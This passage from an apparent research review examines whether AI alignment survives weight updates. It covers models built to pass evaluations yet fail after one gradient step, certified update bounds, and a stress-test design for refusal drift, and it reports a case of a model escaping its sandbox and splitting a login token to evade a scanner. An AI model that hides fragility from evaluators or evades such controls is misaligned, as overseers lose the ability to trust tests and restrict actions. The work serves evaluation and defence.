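A tester can work out the product $w_1 w_2$ from the model's answers, but not $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which mostly determines the size of the change from an update.

The full proof uses the same trick with matrices. If a network ends in two linear layers, $W_1$ followed by $W_2$, then for any invertible matrix $A$

$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 A)(A^{-1} W_1)$$

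so inserting $A$ leaves every answer unchanged but alters the gradients. In the example, $A$ is the number 0.1. With only one hidden unit, a step can push the answer in just one direction. With two or more, Bakman and colleagues show that some $A$ makes a single step on $V$ produce any chosen forbidden answer.

For every model that stays aligned after the update, there is therefore another that gives the same answers before the update but a forbidden one after it. A black-box tester gets identical results from both, so the unsafe model passes any test that the safe one passes.

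The formal proof assumes a squared-error loss and an update to only the last two layers. It also starts from a simple network that closely approximates the original model, not from a transformer. The model must make some error on $V$, because otherwise the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. Bakman and colleagues say the construction extends to other loss functions.

### More hidden units, more room to hide

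A second theorem covers how much misbehaviour one step can release. Each forbidden pair adds an equation that $A$ must satisfy, and each hidden unit adds an unknown. A layer with 1,000 hidden units can therefore hide up to 999 forbidden pairs, all of which appear after the same step. The theorem does not imply that wider networks actually hide more.

To test the prediction, Bakman and colleagues attached LoRA adapters of four sizes to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained them to hide random ten-token sequences. A sequence counted as hidden if the model gave it a probability of at most 10% before the update step and at least 90% after it. The number of sequences the model could hide grew roughly in proportion to the adapter's rank, which sets how many trainable weights the adapter has. Every run used the same 3-billion-parameter model, so the result is about adapter size, although the paper presents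 it as growth with model scale.

### Language models that fail after one step

The theorems do not establish whether a working language model can behave like this. To find out, Bakman and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 to fail after an update. They then gave these fragile models and the ordinary ones a single gradient step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. This is a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning, not test-time training on a long task.

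They measured three behaviours. For jailbreak safety, Llama-Guard-3-8B judged the models' answers to harmful requests, including about 500 from AdvBench. The honesty test used trivia questions, and the privacy test asked for facts about invented authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten. Each cell gives the rate before and after the step:

| Model | Harmful answers (AdvBench) | Correct trivia answers (TriviaQA) | Score on "forgotten" facts |
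|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 2.5% → 2.7% | 58.8% → 58.2% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama, fragile | 4.6% → 91.5% | 54.9% → 6.2% | 0% → 100% |
| Mistral, ordinary | 14.8% → 19.1% | 63.5% → 67.2% | 12.5% → 15.0% |
| Mistral, fragile | 5.2% → 95.6% | 61.4% → 12.6% | 0% → 100% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model gave fewer harmful answers on AdvBench than the ordinary one, so an evaluator choosing between them on that test alone would have picked the model that failed after the update.

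The fragile models largely kept their general knowledge. In the privacy experiment, the fragile Llama scored 0.933 on general factual questions before the step and 0.927 after it. The failure also lasted through further training. The fragile Llama gave harmful answers to 97.5% of AdvBench requests after 20 steps on the same harmless examples and 81.5% after 200. With other Alpaca examples, the rate was 68.3% after 200 steps, so longer training restored some refusals but far from all.

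The kind of update data mattered more than the number of steps. One step on Dolly, another set of general instructions, raised the fragile Llama's harmful rate to 77.7%, but a step on GSM8K mathematics problems raised it to only 7.7%. Another fragile Llama, built for steps ten times larger, failed after a mathematics update. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated its AdvBench answers at 4.85 on average, on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). With steps ten times smaller than in the main experiment, the researchers could not produce the effect. Their models either failed the tests before the update or did not change after it.

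### How far the result reaches

Both theorems prove that fragile models exist, but Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces them. In a blog post about the work, *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, one of the researchers calls that unlikely but worth investigating. Bakman and colleagues suggest that milder forms of fragility, in which a model loses its alignment over several harmless updates, may occur naturally. The fine-tuning results in earlier sections fit that suggestion.

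The ordinary models in the experiment better represent what most operators would see. Llama's refusals hardly changed with any of the four sets of update data. Mistral's harmful rate on AdvBench rose from 14.8% to as much as 21.4%, with the highest rate after a step on mathematics. That rise is concerning but much smaller than the fragile version's. These figures were measured after a single step, so they are weak evidence about the effect of hundreds of steps.

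A test can also provide useful evidence without guaranteeing how a model will behave after an update. If many models trained in the same way have kept their refusals after similar updates, an evaluator has some reason to expect the same of the next one. That confidence comes from knowing how the developer trained the model and from earlier tests after updates, so asking the unmodified checkpoint more questions would not add to it. This evidence offers little protection against a developer who wants to deceive the evaluator.

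The fragile language models are not identical to the ordinary ones, so a thorough enough test might tell them apart before any update. Bakman and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that a developer could prepare a fragile model to pass any fixed benchmark. An evaluator who suspected deception would at least need questions that the developer had not seen.

The simplest way around the theorem is to run the update and test again, because the theorem covers only tests of the current model. A short summary of *Hair-Trigger Alignment* lists post-update behaviour, the weights and the update rule among the things that certification should examine. But retesting covers only the updates the evaluator has tried. Someone who updated the fragile Llama on mathematics would have found 7.7% harmful answers and might have approved it, although a step on general instructions would have taken the rate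 above 90%. A long task applies many updates in sequence, and no evaluator can try every order of every text. Testing saved states from realistic episodes covers more of these cases, but not all of them.

### Models trained through their own updates

Neither the theorems nor the experiments cover models built for test-time training, so the following is inference from their update rules.

If a model updates its weights as it reads, a black-box test can also examine it after an update. For example, if an evaluator gives TTT-E2E 30,000 tokens of text and then a harmful request, the model has already taken about 29 update steps when it answers. The theorem applies to short probes, which end before the first update, so it does not rule out learning something from this answer.

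Short probes have a more basic problem with In-Place TTT, because the trained filter that computes its update targets has no effect on any answer until the first chunk of text is full. Two models with completely different filters but otherwise identical weights would respond identically to every 800-token probe, then diverge after 1,024 tokens. This requires no special choice of $A$.

Training through the update rule could also make accidental fragility less likely. Ordinary training does not favour the weights (1, 1) over (10, 0.1), because both give the same loss. TTT-E2E's outer loop measures the loss after the step, so it would favour whichever pair then predicts the next batch better. However, this protects only what the loss measures, which would not include later refusals if developers taught refusing only in short chats. A dishonest developer could also use this kind of training to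 control how the model behaves after an update.

### Certifying a region of weights

The theorem does not apply to an evaluator who can read the weights. Such an evaluator can sometimes prove that an update is safe before anyone runs it. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling et al., 2025) describes how to compute a region around the current weights in which every model meets a chosen standard, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. After each update, the operator moves any weight that has left the box back to the nearest limit. The guarantee then holds for any training algorithm and any update data, including data that an attacker chose.

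The two-weight models give the same answer to every question, but their weights have different safe margins. Suppose that the answer to $x = 1$ must stay at or above 0.9, and that both weights in a model get the same margin. Around (1, 1), each weight can safely move by 0.051. Around (10, 0.1), each can move by only 0.0099, because a small change in $w_2$ has a large effect when $w_1$ is 10. The step from the earlier table fits inside the box around (1, 1). In the second model, the same step would take $w_2$ down to 0, so the operator stops it at about 0.09, and the answer is 0.90 instead of 0.

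For larger networks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper limit for each value through the network instead of a single number. The resulting range must contain every possible output, so the method will not approve unsafe weights on the inputs it checks. It may reject safe weights, because the range can be much wider than the outputs the models really produce. Extending the result to new inputs of the same kind requires a statistical margin, which is about 3.9 percentage points under their formula with 1,000 test inputs and 95% confidence.

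The certified networks are tiny by the standards of language models. One was an image classifier with two small convolutional layers and a dense layer. In ResNet18, a larger image network, only the final classifier was certified and updated. In the language experiments, the certified part was a single linear layer that sorted text as hateful or not, or by sentiment, using numerical summaries from frozen language models. None of the experiments certified the refusals of a model that writes text.

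Computing the bounds takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network. In a timing test on two small digit-recognition tasks, the whole procedure took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for plain training. The restriction on learning can be a bigger drawback. In one digit experiment, a model confined to its box reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used sample data from that task to choose which weights to leave free, but an operator of a general assistant rarely knows what text will come next.

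Depth is the main obstacle to using this method on a large model. The ranges widen from layer to layer, so the early layers can change very little. That is less of a problem for TTT-E2E, which changes only late layers, but the method would still have to bound six or more transformer blocks, including their attention. The operator would also need to define a refusal precisely enough to calculate with, which is difficult. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, extended the approach to agents that choose actions, but their definition of safety requires a list of the unsafe actions in every possible state. They could write that list for small grid worlds such as Frozen Lake, where the agent must avoid holes in the ice, but nobody can list every harmful request and every harmful answer to it.

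Studies of text-generating language models offer weaker assurance. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three chat models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on tasks and answers that the models generated themselves. Refusal rates on AdvBench fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps. Khattar and colleagues found a much smaller drop after majority-vote training on mathematics, perhaps partly because they trained for half as many steps with smaller batches.

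Liu, Fu and Ho then identified the internal features that contributed most to refusals, less than 2% of the total, and penalised updates that changed them. They report that this preserved refusals with little loss of ability. Under their theorem, if the penalty term stays below $\epsilon$, the average probability of refusing changes by at most $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant. But unlike a box, a penalty discourages large changes without forbidding them, so nothing ensures in advance that the term will stay small. It is also hard to see how the bound could hold unless the protected features control refusals, since the other features are free to change. They treat that as a question for experiments, so the practical assurance still rests partly on testing.

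## When lower loss does not change what the model says

Retesting a model after an update helps only if the evaluator measures the right thing. A test-time update can make the right answer much more probable while the model keeps writing the same wrong one. In *Deployment-Memory LLM Test-Time Training Should Require Behavioral Evidence Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with invented facts and set out what evidence would show that an update has taught a model something. They used small LoRA updates on released Qwen3 models that had not been prepared for test-time training.

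### Three levels of evidence

Suppose a user mentions that she is vegetarian and asks for a dinner idea in a later session. An update on her remark may lower the model's loss on that sentence, but she will care whether the model suggests grilled chicken. Song and colleagues use this example to introduce three levels of evidence:

| Level | Typical evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to a stream | Lower loss on nearby text, better long-context accuracy, higher reward | The update helps with the current text or task |
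| Storage inside the model | A higher probability for the right answer once the text is gone, or retrieval of a hidden fact | The model's state holds something from the text |
| Later behaviour | Answers, choices or actions that use a fact stated once, even after rewording, delay or contradiction | The model can use what it learned |

People often cite a result as support for a stronger claim than it justifies. For example, they may cite lower loss on the next pages of a book as evidence that a model can learn about its users. Song and colleagues call this evidence migration, and they attribute it more to later citations and summaries than to the original papers.

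An assistant that is told a fact once has to produce it later, in a different conversation, and loss on nearby text does not test whether it can. One could argue that lower loss is already a change in behaviour, because predicting text is what a language model does. Song and colleagues accept this argument for a long stream of similar text, where better prediction may be the whole aim.

### The audit of 24 papers

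Song and colleagues screened 41 records available up to April 2026 and rated 24 papers by the strongest claim that their results directly support. Ten papers supported adaptation to a stream or task, though some of these bordered on storage, and eight supported storage. None of these 18 papers, all about learning methods, reached the third level, later behaviour. The other six are benchmarks of assistants' memory, such as LongMemEval, which test later behaviour but do not show that weight updates can produce it.

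In-Place TTT and TTRL received the lowest rating and TTT-E2E the middle one. TTT-E2E's rating looks generous because it rests partly on retrieving facts hidden in long texts, a task on which its updates brought no improvement. One author assigned all the ratings, and Song and colleagues do not present the audit as a systematic review.

The audit may have underrated SEAL, a method from MIT in which a model writes its own training material. According to the audit, the missing evidence is recall of new information without the original text, but Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a short passage, then asked questions about it without showing the passage. Training on the passage alone raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Accuracy reached 39.7% when the model also trained on implications it had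 drawn from the passage, and 47.0% after reinforcement learning that rewarded useful implications.

The model already knew some of these facts, since it answered a third of the questions before any training. Its accuracy on earlier passages also declined gradually as it trained on later ones. But the results suggest that the form of the text matters a great deal. An agent that restates a document in its reasoning and updates its weights on that reasoning may retain more than one that only reads the document.

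### Forty-eight invented codes

Each fact in Song and colleagues' main experiment linked an invented name to an invented access code, such as belisar-archive to sovem-657, so the model could not have learned it earlier. The model took one gradient step on a sentence that stated the fact. The experimenters then removed the sentence and asked for the code directly, in different words, and after a delay. They asked 48 questions of each kind.

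The model answered by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. An answer counted as correct if its first line contained the code. The experimenters also measured the loss on the original sentence and on the correct answers, before and after the step:

| Model | Change in loss on the sentence | Change in loss on the direct answer | Change in loss on the reworded answer | Correct free answers, all three kinds |
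|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −1.151 | −0.674 | −0.714 | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.218 | −0.529 | −0.531 | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.966 | −0.504 | −0.463 | 0% |

If the loss is averaged over tokens, as is usual, a fall of 0.674 nats nearly doubles the probability of a typical token in the right code. Yet all 432 free answers were wrong. The 1.7B model also scored zero with two other random seeds.

In one published example, the 1.7B model's loss on the code nexil-774 fell from 5.29 to 4.70, which raises a typical token's probability from about 0.5% to 0.9%. Other tokens were still more probable, so the model answered 1234567890. It gave the same answer in all six examples of one-step updates, including one where the right code already ranked first among the candidates the experimenters compared.

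The evaluator also gives the model help when computing the loss that it does not get in normal use. The evaluator supplies the correct tokens up to each point, which is known as teacher forcing, and scores only the model's prediction of the next one. When the model writes freely, an early mistake can throw off everything after it. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) found a similar gap for methods that deliberately rewrite weights to change single facts. The edits scored about 96% in tests that supplied the right tokens and cut each answer to the right length, but only 38.5% when Llama-2-7b-chat answered questions normally.

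Even when a model trains on much more text, lower loss does not necessarily change what it says. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) examined models after further training on news articles. Their perplexity on the relevant articles was no different for questions they answered correctly than for questions they got wrong.

### Recall after more steps

Song and colleagues also gave the 1.7B model more steps on each fact. Four steps produced no recall. Sixteen produced a good deal, but they also changed most of the model's answers to unrelated questions:

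| Steps | Direct recall | Reworded | Delayed | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 141 of 144 |
| 4 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 135 of 144 |
| 16 | 35 of 48 | 26 of 48 | 35 of 48 | 14 of 144 |

The experiments included no settings between 4 and 16 steps, so one in that range may store the code with less damage. A design that uses an outer loop to prepare the starting weights for updating might also do better, although TTT-E2E's poor recall is not encouraging.

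Another test gave each model a code and then a correction. After a one-step update, the three models gave neither the old code nor the new one in any of 72 cases. When the experimenters kept the correction as a written note and deleted the old code, the models gave only the new code in 68 cases. In the other four they mentioned both codes, which counted as a failure. At least one of those four answers, "revok-247, not lixume-235", was correct, so the scoring was strict.

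### Controls for a claim of learning

When updates accumulate over a long text, a single update can look more effective than it is. Song and colleagues therefore ask researchers to compare a model that is reset before each item with one that keeps updating. In a check on ordinary passages, one update lowered the 1.7B model's loss on the next chunk by 0.063 nats, while continuous updating lowered it by 0.384. The same comparison could show whether a model's failure to refuse late in an episode depends on accumulated updates or only on the latest text.

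The evaluator has to remove the original text before testing the model, because the model can copy a fact that is still in its context window. With a LoRA adapter, the evaluator can start a new prompt and keep the adapter. That does not work for TTT-E2E, because a new input also resets its fast weights. The evaluator instead has to continue the episode until the text has left the attention window. *Nested Learning* (2025) classifies test-time training as a form of in-context learning, on the grounds that the knowledge does not persist once the context is removed.

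A model may give the right answer only to the exact wording it trained on, or only immediately after training. The evaluator should therefore reword the question and put unrelated tasks between training and testing. In tests by Yang and colleagues, just adding context such as task instructions before the question lowered one editing method's score on Llama-3-8b from 99.8% to 41.2%.

**Unrelated behaviour.** The table of steps shows why this check is necessary. Anyone who looked only at recall would have preferred the sixteen-step update.

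As a matched baseline, the evaluator stores the same facts as text outside the weights and asks the same questions. In the main experiment, a keyword search found the right sentence for all 48 codes, and the 1.7B model then answered every question correctly. The zero scores therefore came from the weight updates, not from unanswerable questions.

The search did much worse on harder versions. When the stored sentences used different wording and the memory contained similar decoys, the top result was wrong all 48 times. When the memory held both an old code and its correction, the top result was always the old code. A written memory also needs testing, especially if it stores permissions or safety rules that can change.

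A baseline can also show that a test is uninformative. Song and colleagues taught the 1.7B model 24 rules for carrying out a task, and after one-step updates it followed none of them. But even when it could see the rule, it succeeded only 14, 8 and 4 times out of 24 on the three kinds of question, so its failure after the updates is weak evidence that they didn't work. The evidence is stronger for user preferences, because the model followed 21 or 22 of 24 when it could see them and none after the updates.

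Other recent work also finds that memory in weights is weak. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) proposes a method that stores conversations in weights without gradient steps. Used alone, this method scored 15.0–15.6% on a version of LongMemEval. In a separate test on synthetic histories, test-time training stayed below 5%. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) found that memory in weights did not consistently beat memory held in context at learning tasks either, though it might still be better suited to skills than to facts.

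### Loss, recall and refusals

Song and colleagues did not measure refusals or any other safety behaviour. In the appendices, they propose tests of deleting a user's data and of leaks between users, but report no results. The audit lists the workshop version of *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, which did measure refusals, only as background.

If an operator trains a model on its safety rules during use and its loss on those rules falls, this does not show that the model follows them. In the experiment, lower loss on a code did not lead the model to write it. For the same reason, neither a large change in the weights nor a lower loss on harmful text is enough to show that refusals have weakened.

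Average loss can also barely change when a model's refusals do. Suppose an update reduces the probability of a refusal's first token from 90% to 10%. The loss on that token rises by 2.2 nats, but this adds only about 0.002 to an average over 1,000 tokens.

A document could change a model's refusals even if the model cannot recall the document. To write an invented code, the model has to produce several unlikely tokens in a row, whereas a refusal may depend on a close choice at the start of the answer. Suppose a model is 45% likely to begin by complying and 55% likely to begin by refusing, and an update shifts the odds towards complying by 0.5 nats, about as much as the one-step updates shifted the codes. The probability of complying rises to 57%, and under greedy decoding the model switches from refusing to complying. The same shift would raise the probability of a code token from 0.5% to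 only 0.8%, with no visible effect.

Song and colleagues' results are slight evidence that other behaviour can change before recall appears. With a larger LoRA adapter, the 1.7B model changed 1 of its 144 answers to unrelated questions after one step and 13 after four, but it still could not recall any of the codes. None of those questions tested whether the model would refuse a request.

A fact that a model fails to recall may still be in its weights, as with the very small Titans model. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes a model whose score on open trivia questions fell from 65.0% to 44.0% after fine-tuning on a specialised subject, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. A model that fails to produce a fact in one test might therefore still produce it under a different prompt, which matters if the fact is, for example, a customer's address.

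Evaluators who already ask the model questions to test unrelated behaviour can add harmful requests with little extra work. They should sample several answers to each request, because greedy decoding does not show changes in probability that are too small to change which token is most probable.

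## A stress test over a long episode

To measure drift in refusals, an evaluator has to give a model harmful requests late in a long episode and compare its answers with those of a copy that read the same text without updating its weights. No published experiment appears to have done this with a model that updates its weights as it reads, so the design below combines methods from other work. The resets come from Song and colleagues' work on invented codes, and the restored states and replayed text come from Luo and colleagues' experiments with TTT-E2E. The matched short tests come from research on agents with fixed weights. The design applies to weight updates made within a sequence, and its figures assume one update every 1K tokens, as in TTT-E2E.

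### Four arms

The evaluator gives the model the same probes under four conditions, or arms:

| Arm | Fast weights when the model answers | Earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| Updates on | $W_i$ | the episode so far |
| Updates off | $W_0$ throughout | the same text |
| Reset | $W_0$, restored just before the probe | the same text, with the attention cache left as it was |
| Fresh start | $W_0$ | none |

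If $R$ is the share of probes that the model fulfils in each arm, then

$$R_{\text{on}} - R_{\text{fresh}} = (R_{\text{on}} - R_{\text{off}}) + (R_{\text{off}} - R_{\text{fresh}})$$

The difference between updates on and updates off is drift, and the difference between updates off and a fresh start is the ordinary effect of a long context. An evaluator who only compared the end of an episode with a fresh start would measure the sum of the two.

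The reset arm shows how much of the drift is stored in the weights and how much in the attention cache. A reset restores the weights but keeps the cache, whose keys and values the model computed with its updated weights, so some influence of the updates can remain. Suppose the model fulfils 9% of probes with updates on, 6% after a reset, 5% with updates off and 2% from a fresh start. Long context then accounts for 3 of the 7 percentage points above the fresh start, and drift accounts for the other 4. A reset removes 3 of those 4, and the last one remains through the cache. The evaluator must not recompute the cache with $W_0$, because that would turn the reset arm into a second updates-off arm.

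Turning updates off can also damage a model that relies on them, such as TTT-E2E. Every arm therefore needs ordinary questions to check whether the model still works. If a full-attention model trained on the same data exists, it can provide a second estimate of the long-context effect. The updates-off arm is of little use for Gated DeltaNet because its memory was running throughout training.

### Probes on forked copies

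After 0, 8, 32 and 128 updates, the evaluator pauses the episode and copies the model's weights and everything else it carries forward. Each probe runs on its own copy with updates paused. The evaluator then deletes the copies and resumes the original episode unchanged.

If the probes ran in the episode, the model would learn from them. Twenty probes of 800 tokens come to about 16K tokens, enough for 16 extra updates, which is half as many as the episode's text would have caused by the 32-update mark. Judging by the majority-vote experiments, these updates could make the model look safer than it is. The model's earlier refusals would also stay in its context as examples to follow.

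At the 0-update mark, the model has read nothing and all four arms are identical, so a difference larger than chance means the test software has a fault. After 8 updates, the whole text still fits in TTT-E2E's 8K window, so a difference between updates on and off can't come from text the model has lost. By the later marks, most of the text has left the window. Titans updates at every token, so its marks would have to be token counts.

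Pausing the updates lets the evaluator measure one state exactly, but a user's model would keep updating during a long answer. If answers often exceed 1K tokens, the evaluator should repeat some probes with updates running.

Some probes should test a rule from the start of the episode, such as never sending customer records outside the company. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) examines cases in which an agent finishes its task but an earlier safety constraint no longer governs its actions. A refusal test would miss this, because a request late in the episode may be harmless except that it breaks the rule. If the agent summarises its history to save space, the summary may also omit the rule. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, explains that optimising a summary for the task does not favour keeping a constraint that has not come up again. All arms that include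 earlier text should therefore receive the same summaries.

For agents with tools, the evaluator should also log every action the agent takes before it refuses. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) found in *When Refusals Fail* that agents sometimes refused only after starting a harmful task, when they might already have gathered information or called outside services.

### What the model reads

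In the majority-vote experiments, drift depended heavily on the training text, so the stress test needs more than one kind of text. Four kinds cover much of what an agent would meet in normal use.

**Routine work** consists of source code, documents and tool output from the tasks the operator expects. It is the best guide to the drift most users would see. Majority-vote training on mathematics hardly changed refusals, but that training used a different kind of update and far less varied text.

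**Benign compliance** is a long run of harmless requests, each followed by a helpful answer. There is more reason to expect drift here, because ordinary instructions weakened refusals in the majority-vote experiments and in Guo and colleagues' fine-tuning. The helpful answers might also influence the model through its context alone, so the updates-off arm is essential.

**Corrections** are exchanges in which the user objects and the model gives way, for instance after it has refused something harmless. Updating the weights on these exchanges might teach the model to give in under pressure. This is a guess, since none of the experiments in earlier sections measured it. A matching set in which users ask for more caution would show whether the effect reverses.

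Testing how a model is affected by training on its own output requires the longest episodes. The damage that Luo and colleagues found in TTT-E2E did not show at 16K tokens. Evenly spaced outside text prevented most of the damage, so the evaluator should record how much outside text each episode contains and where in the episode it appears.

None of this text is harmful, so any extra harmful answers would be a side effect of normal use. Text that an attacker has chosen needs a separate test. The four kinds of harmless text should be the same length, because otherwise the number of updates would differ along with the content.

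### Fixed transcripts and live episodes

A fixed transcript makes the comparison clean because every arm gets exactly the same tokens, but a model that only reads a transcript never acts on its changed weights. An evaluator using prepared transcripts would have missed nearly all the harm in Luo and colleagues' two smaller models, because that harm came from the models learning from their own text.

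In a live episode the model writes its own text, chooses its own actions and reads the results. Two live episodes, one with updates and one without, soon contain different text, so a difference in refusals could come from the weights or from the history. Replaying the text separates them:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h(W_i, c_{\text{on}}) - h(W_0, c_{\text{off}}) ={}& [\,h(W_i, c_{\text{on}}) - h(W_0, c_{\text{on}})\,] \\
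&+ [\,h(W_0, c_{\text{on}}) - h(W_0, c_{\text{off}})\,]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $h$ is again the probability of a harmful answer, averaged over probes, and $c_{\text{on}}$ and $c_{\text{off}}$ are the texts of the two live episodes. The evaluator records the episode with updates on, then feeds its text to a copy with updates off, which gives $h(W_0, c_{\text{on}})$. The top line is the drift on that text, and the bottom line is the effect of the updated model's different path.

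Luo and colleagues made this kind of comparison for loss by replaying a degraded stream with updates off and on. It therefore makes sense to run live episodes first and use their recordings as the fixed transcripts. A transcript written by another model can still be useful for comparing several models on identical text.

### How many probes and episodes

Suppose the evaluator wants to tell a harmful rate of 2% from one of 5%. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and requires 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The number of independent probes in each arm is

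$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.95\,]}{(0.05 - 0.02)^2} \approx 585$$

Probes from the same episode are not independent, because they all test a model with the same history. If each episode supplies $m$ probes and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, the evaluator has to multiply $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 20 probes and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9:

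| Probes per episode | Correlation | Probes per arm | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | about 820 | 164 |
| 20 | 0.1 | about 1,700 | 85 |
| 100 | 0.1 | about 6,400 | 64 |
| 20 | 0.3 | about 3,900 | 196 |

Adding probes to the same episodes soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.1, the evaluator would still need 59 episodes even with an unlimited number of probes per episode.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption and may be too low. In Luo and colleagues' late-stream comparisons, all 12 cases of large harm came from 4 of the 24 streams. If each stream supplied three comparisons, large harm occurred in every comparison from those 4 streams and in none from the others, which is a correlation of 1. A refusal test with that correlation would need 585 episodes. Luo and colleagues measured loss, and refusals may vary more within an episode, so the evaluator should estimate the correlation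 in a pilot.

Using the same text and probes in both arms can reduce the number of probes needed. Suppose updates turn 4% of probes from a refusal into a harmful answer and 1% the other way. The rate of harmful answers still rises by 3 points, but a test that compares each probe's answers across the two arms needs only about 435 pairs, before the correction for episodes. AdvBench has only about 500 requests and the example needs 1,700, so requests will also repeat. Answers to the same request are likely to be correlated too, and the analysis has to allow for that.

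Testing four kinds of text at three marks after the start gives 12 comparisons of updates on with updates off. If nothing had drifted and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. The evaluator should therefore name the main comparison in advance, for example the one at 128 updates on routine work. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that researchers fix the stages, checkpoints, information and budgets before testing a claim that an agent fails because a task is long.

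Peng and colleagues also warn that longer tasks produce more failures because they offer more chances to fail. Even without drift, a model that fulfils 2% of harmful requests has a 64% chance of fulfilling at least one in 50, if the outcomes are independent. They propose predicting success on the full task from success on matched short stages, then calculating a residual, the log of the ratio of predicted to actual success. If 50 stages each succeed 98% of the time alone, multiplying those rates gives a prediction of 36% for the whole task. An actual rate of 20% would then give a residual of about 0.6. The residual measures the mismatch but not its cause, which the four arms are meant to identify.

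### What long-context and long-horizon tests have measured

Existing tests measure how episode length affects models that, as far as the test descriptions show, did not update their weights. In the four-arm design, their results correspond to the difference between the updates-off arm and the fresh-start arm.

Hadeliya and colleagues came closest to testing refusal over a long task. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools, and added between 1K and 200K tokens of padding. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200K tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results section. GPT-5 kept refusing most harmful tasks.

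These changes don't necessarily mean more or less harm. At 200K tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete harmless tasks either, so its lower refusal rate did not make it better at carrying out harmful ones. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its new refusals. The figures also come from tests that placed random tokens after the task description. Padding before the task, which is more like an agent's history, reduced performance less in the two models compared.

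*LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes a test of about 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which average 41.9K tokens and were cut to 32K for testing. The researchers also fine-tuned models before the test, and long safety examples improved the results more than short ones mixed with general long-text training. This supports the concern that refusals taught in short chats may not carry over to long episodes, even when the weights stay fixed. However, choosing a safe option from a list is easier than refusing in the middle of a task.

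Other tests cover ability rather than safety. *AgentLongBench* (2026) reports that accuracy falls sharply as episodes grow, and that context length alone does not explain the fall. At the same total length, answers in dense tool logs were harder to find than other answers. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also separates the number of steps from the length of the context, and describes a geometric decay, in which each extra step multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. An evaluator should therefore match the arms on the number and type of steps as well as on tokens.

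In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. According to *The Horizon Gap*, capable models made a profit in most runs, some of which exceeded 20 million tokens, but every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered. The collapses had no clear link to the context window filling up. If refusals failed in the same way, an average over a few runs could hide the failures.

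*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies ten agent-security benchmarks, including AgentHarm, and lists none as testing threats that build up across sessions or through gradual drift. Chu classified them without a second reader, but a few disagreements would still leave most of the ten without such tests.

### An OpenAI model in extended use

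OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared only in long use. During a limited trial of an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, OpenAI observed failures "not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations" and paused access.

In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions, which specified a submission on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the results publicly. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces when the program ran. OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable even when the result is not. A probe consisting of a single harmful question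 would miss this, so a stress test also needs tasks in which the harm takes several steps.

OpenAI says its earlier tests missed these failures, but it does not publish the tests, their length or their results. It says only that evaluations intended for models with shorter tasks may miss such behaviour. The model was also more persistent than earlier ones, which gave up when they met the same restrictions, so its failures don't show how much of the problem came from short tests and how much from a new model. OpenAI does not mention weight updates, so the case is not evidence of drift in the weights.

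OpenAI found that its models were worse at retaining instructions over long runs, and that training them for this kept them aligned for longer. It then rebuilt some of the environments where the model had misbehaved and ran it again with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI notes that the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier action, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. A live stress test has the same problem, so an evaluator needs several runs from each starting point and should not treat one replay without misbehaviour as proof of a fix.

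Outside evaluators could not have used these cases promptly. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

### Claimed rates of drift

Choosing the length of a test would be easier if someone had measured how fast agents drift. Neither of the two published figures that appear to give this rate can be used to choose a test length.

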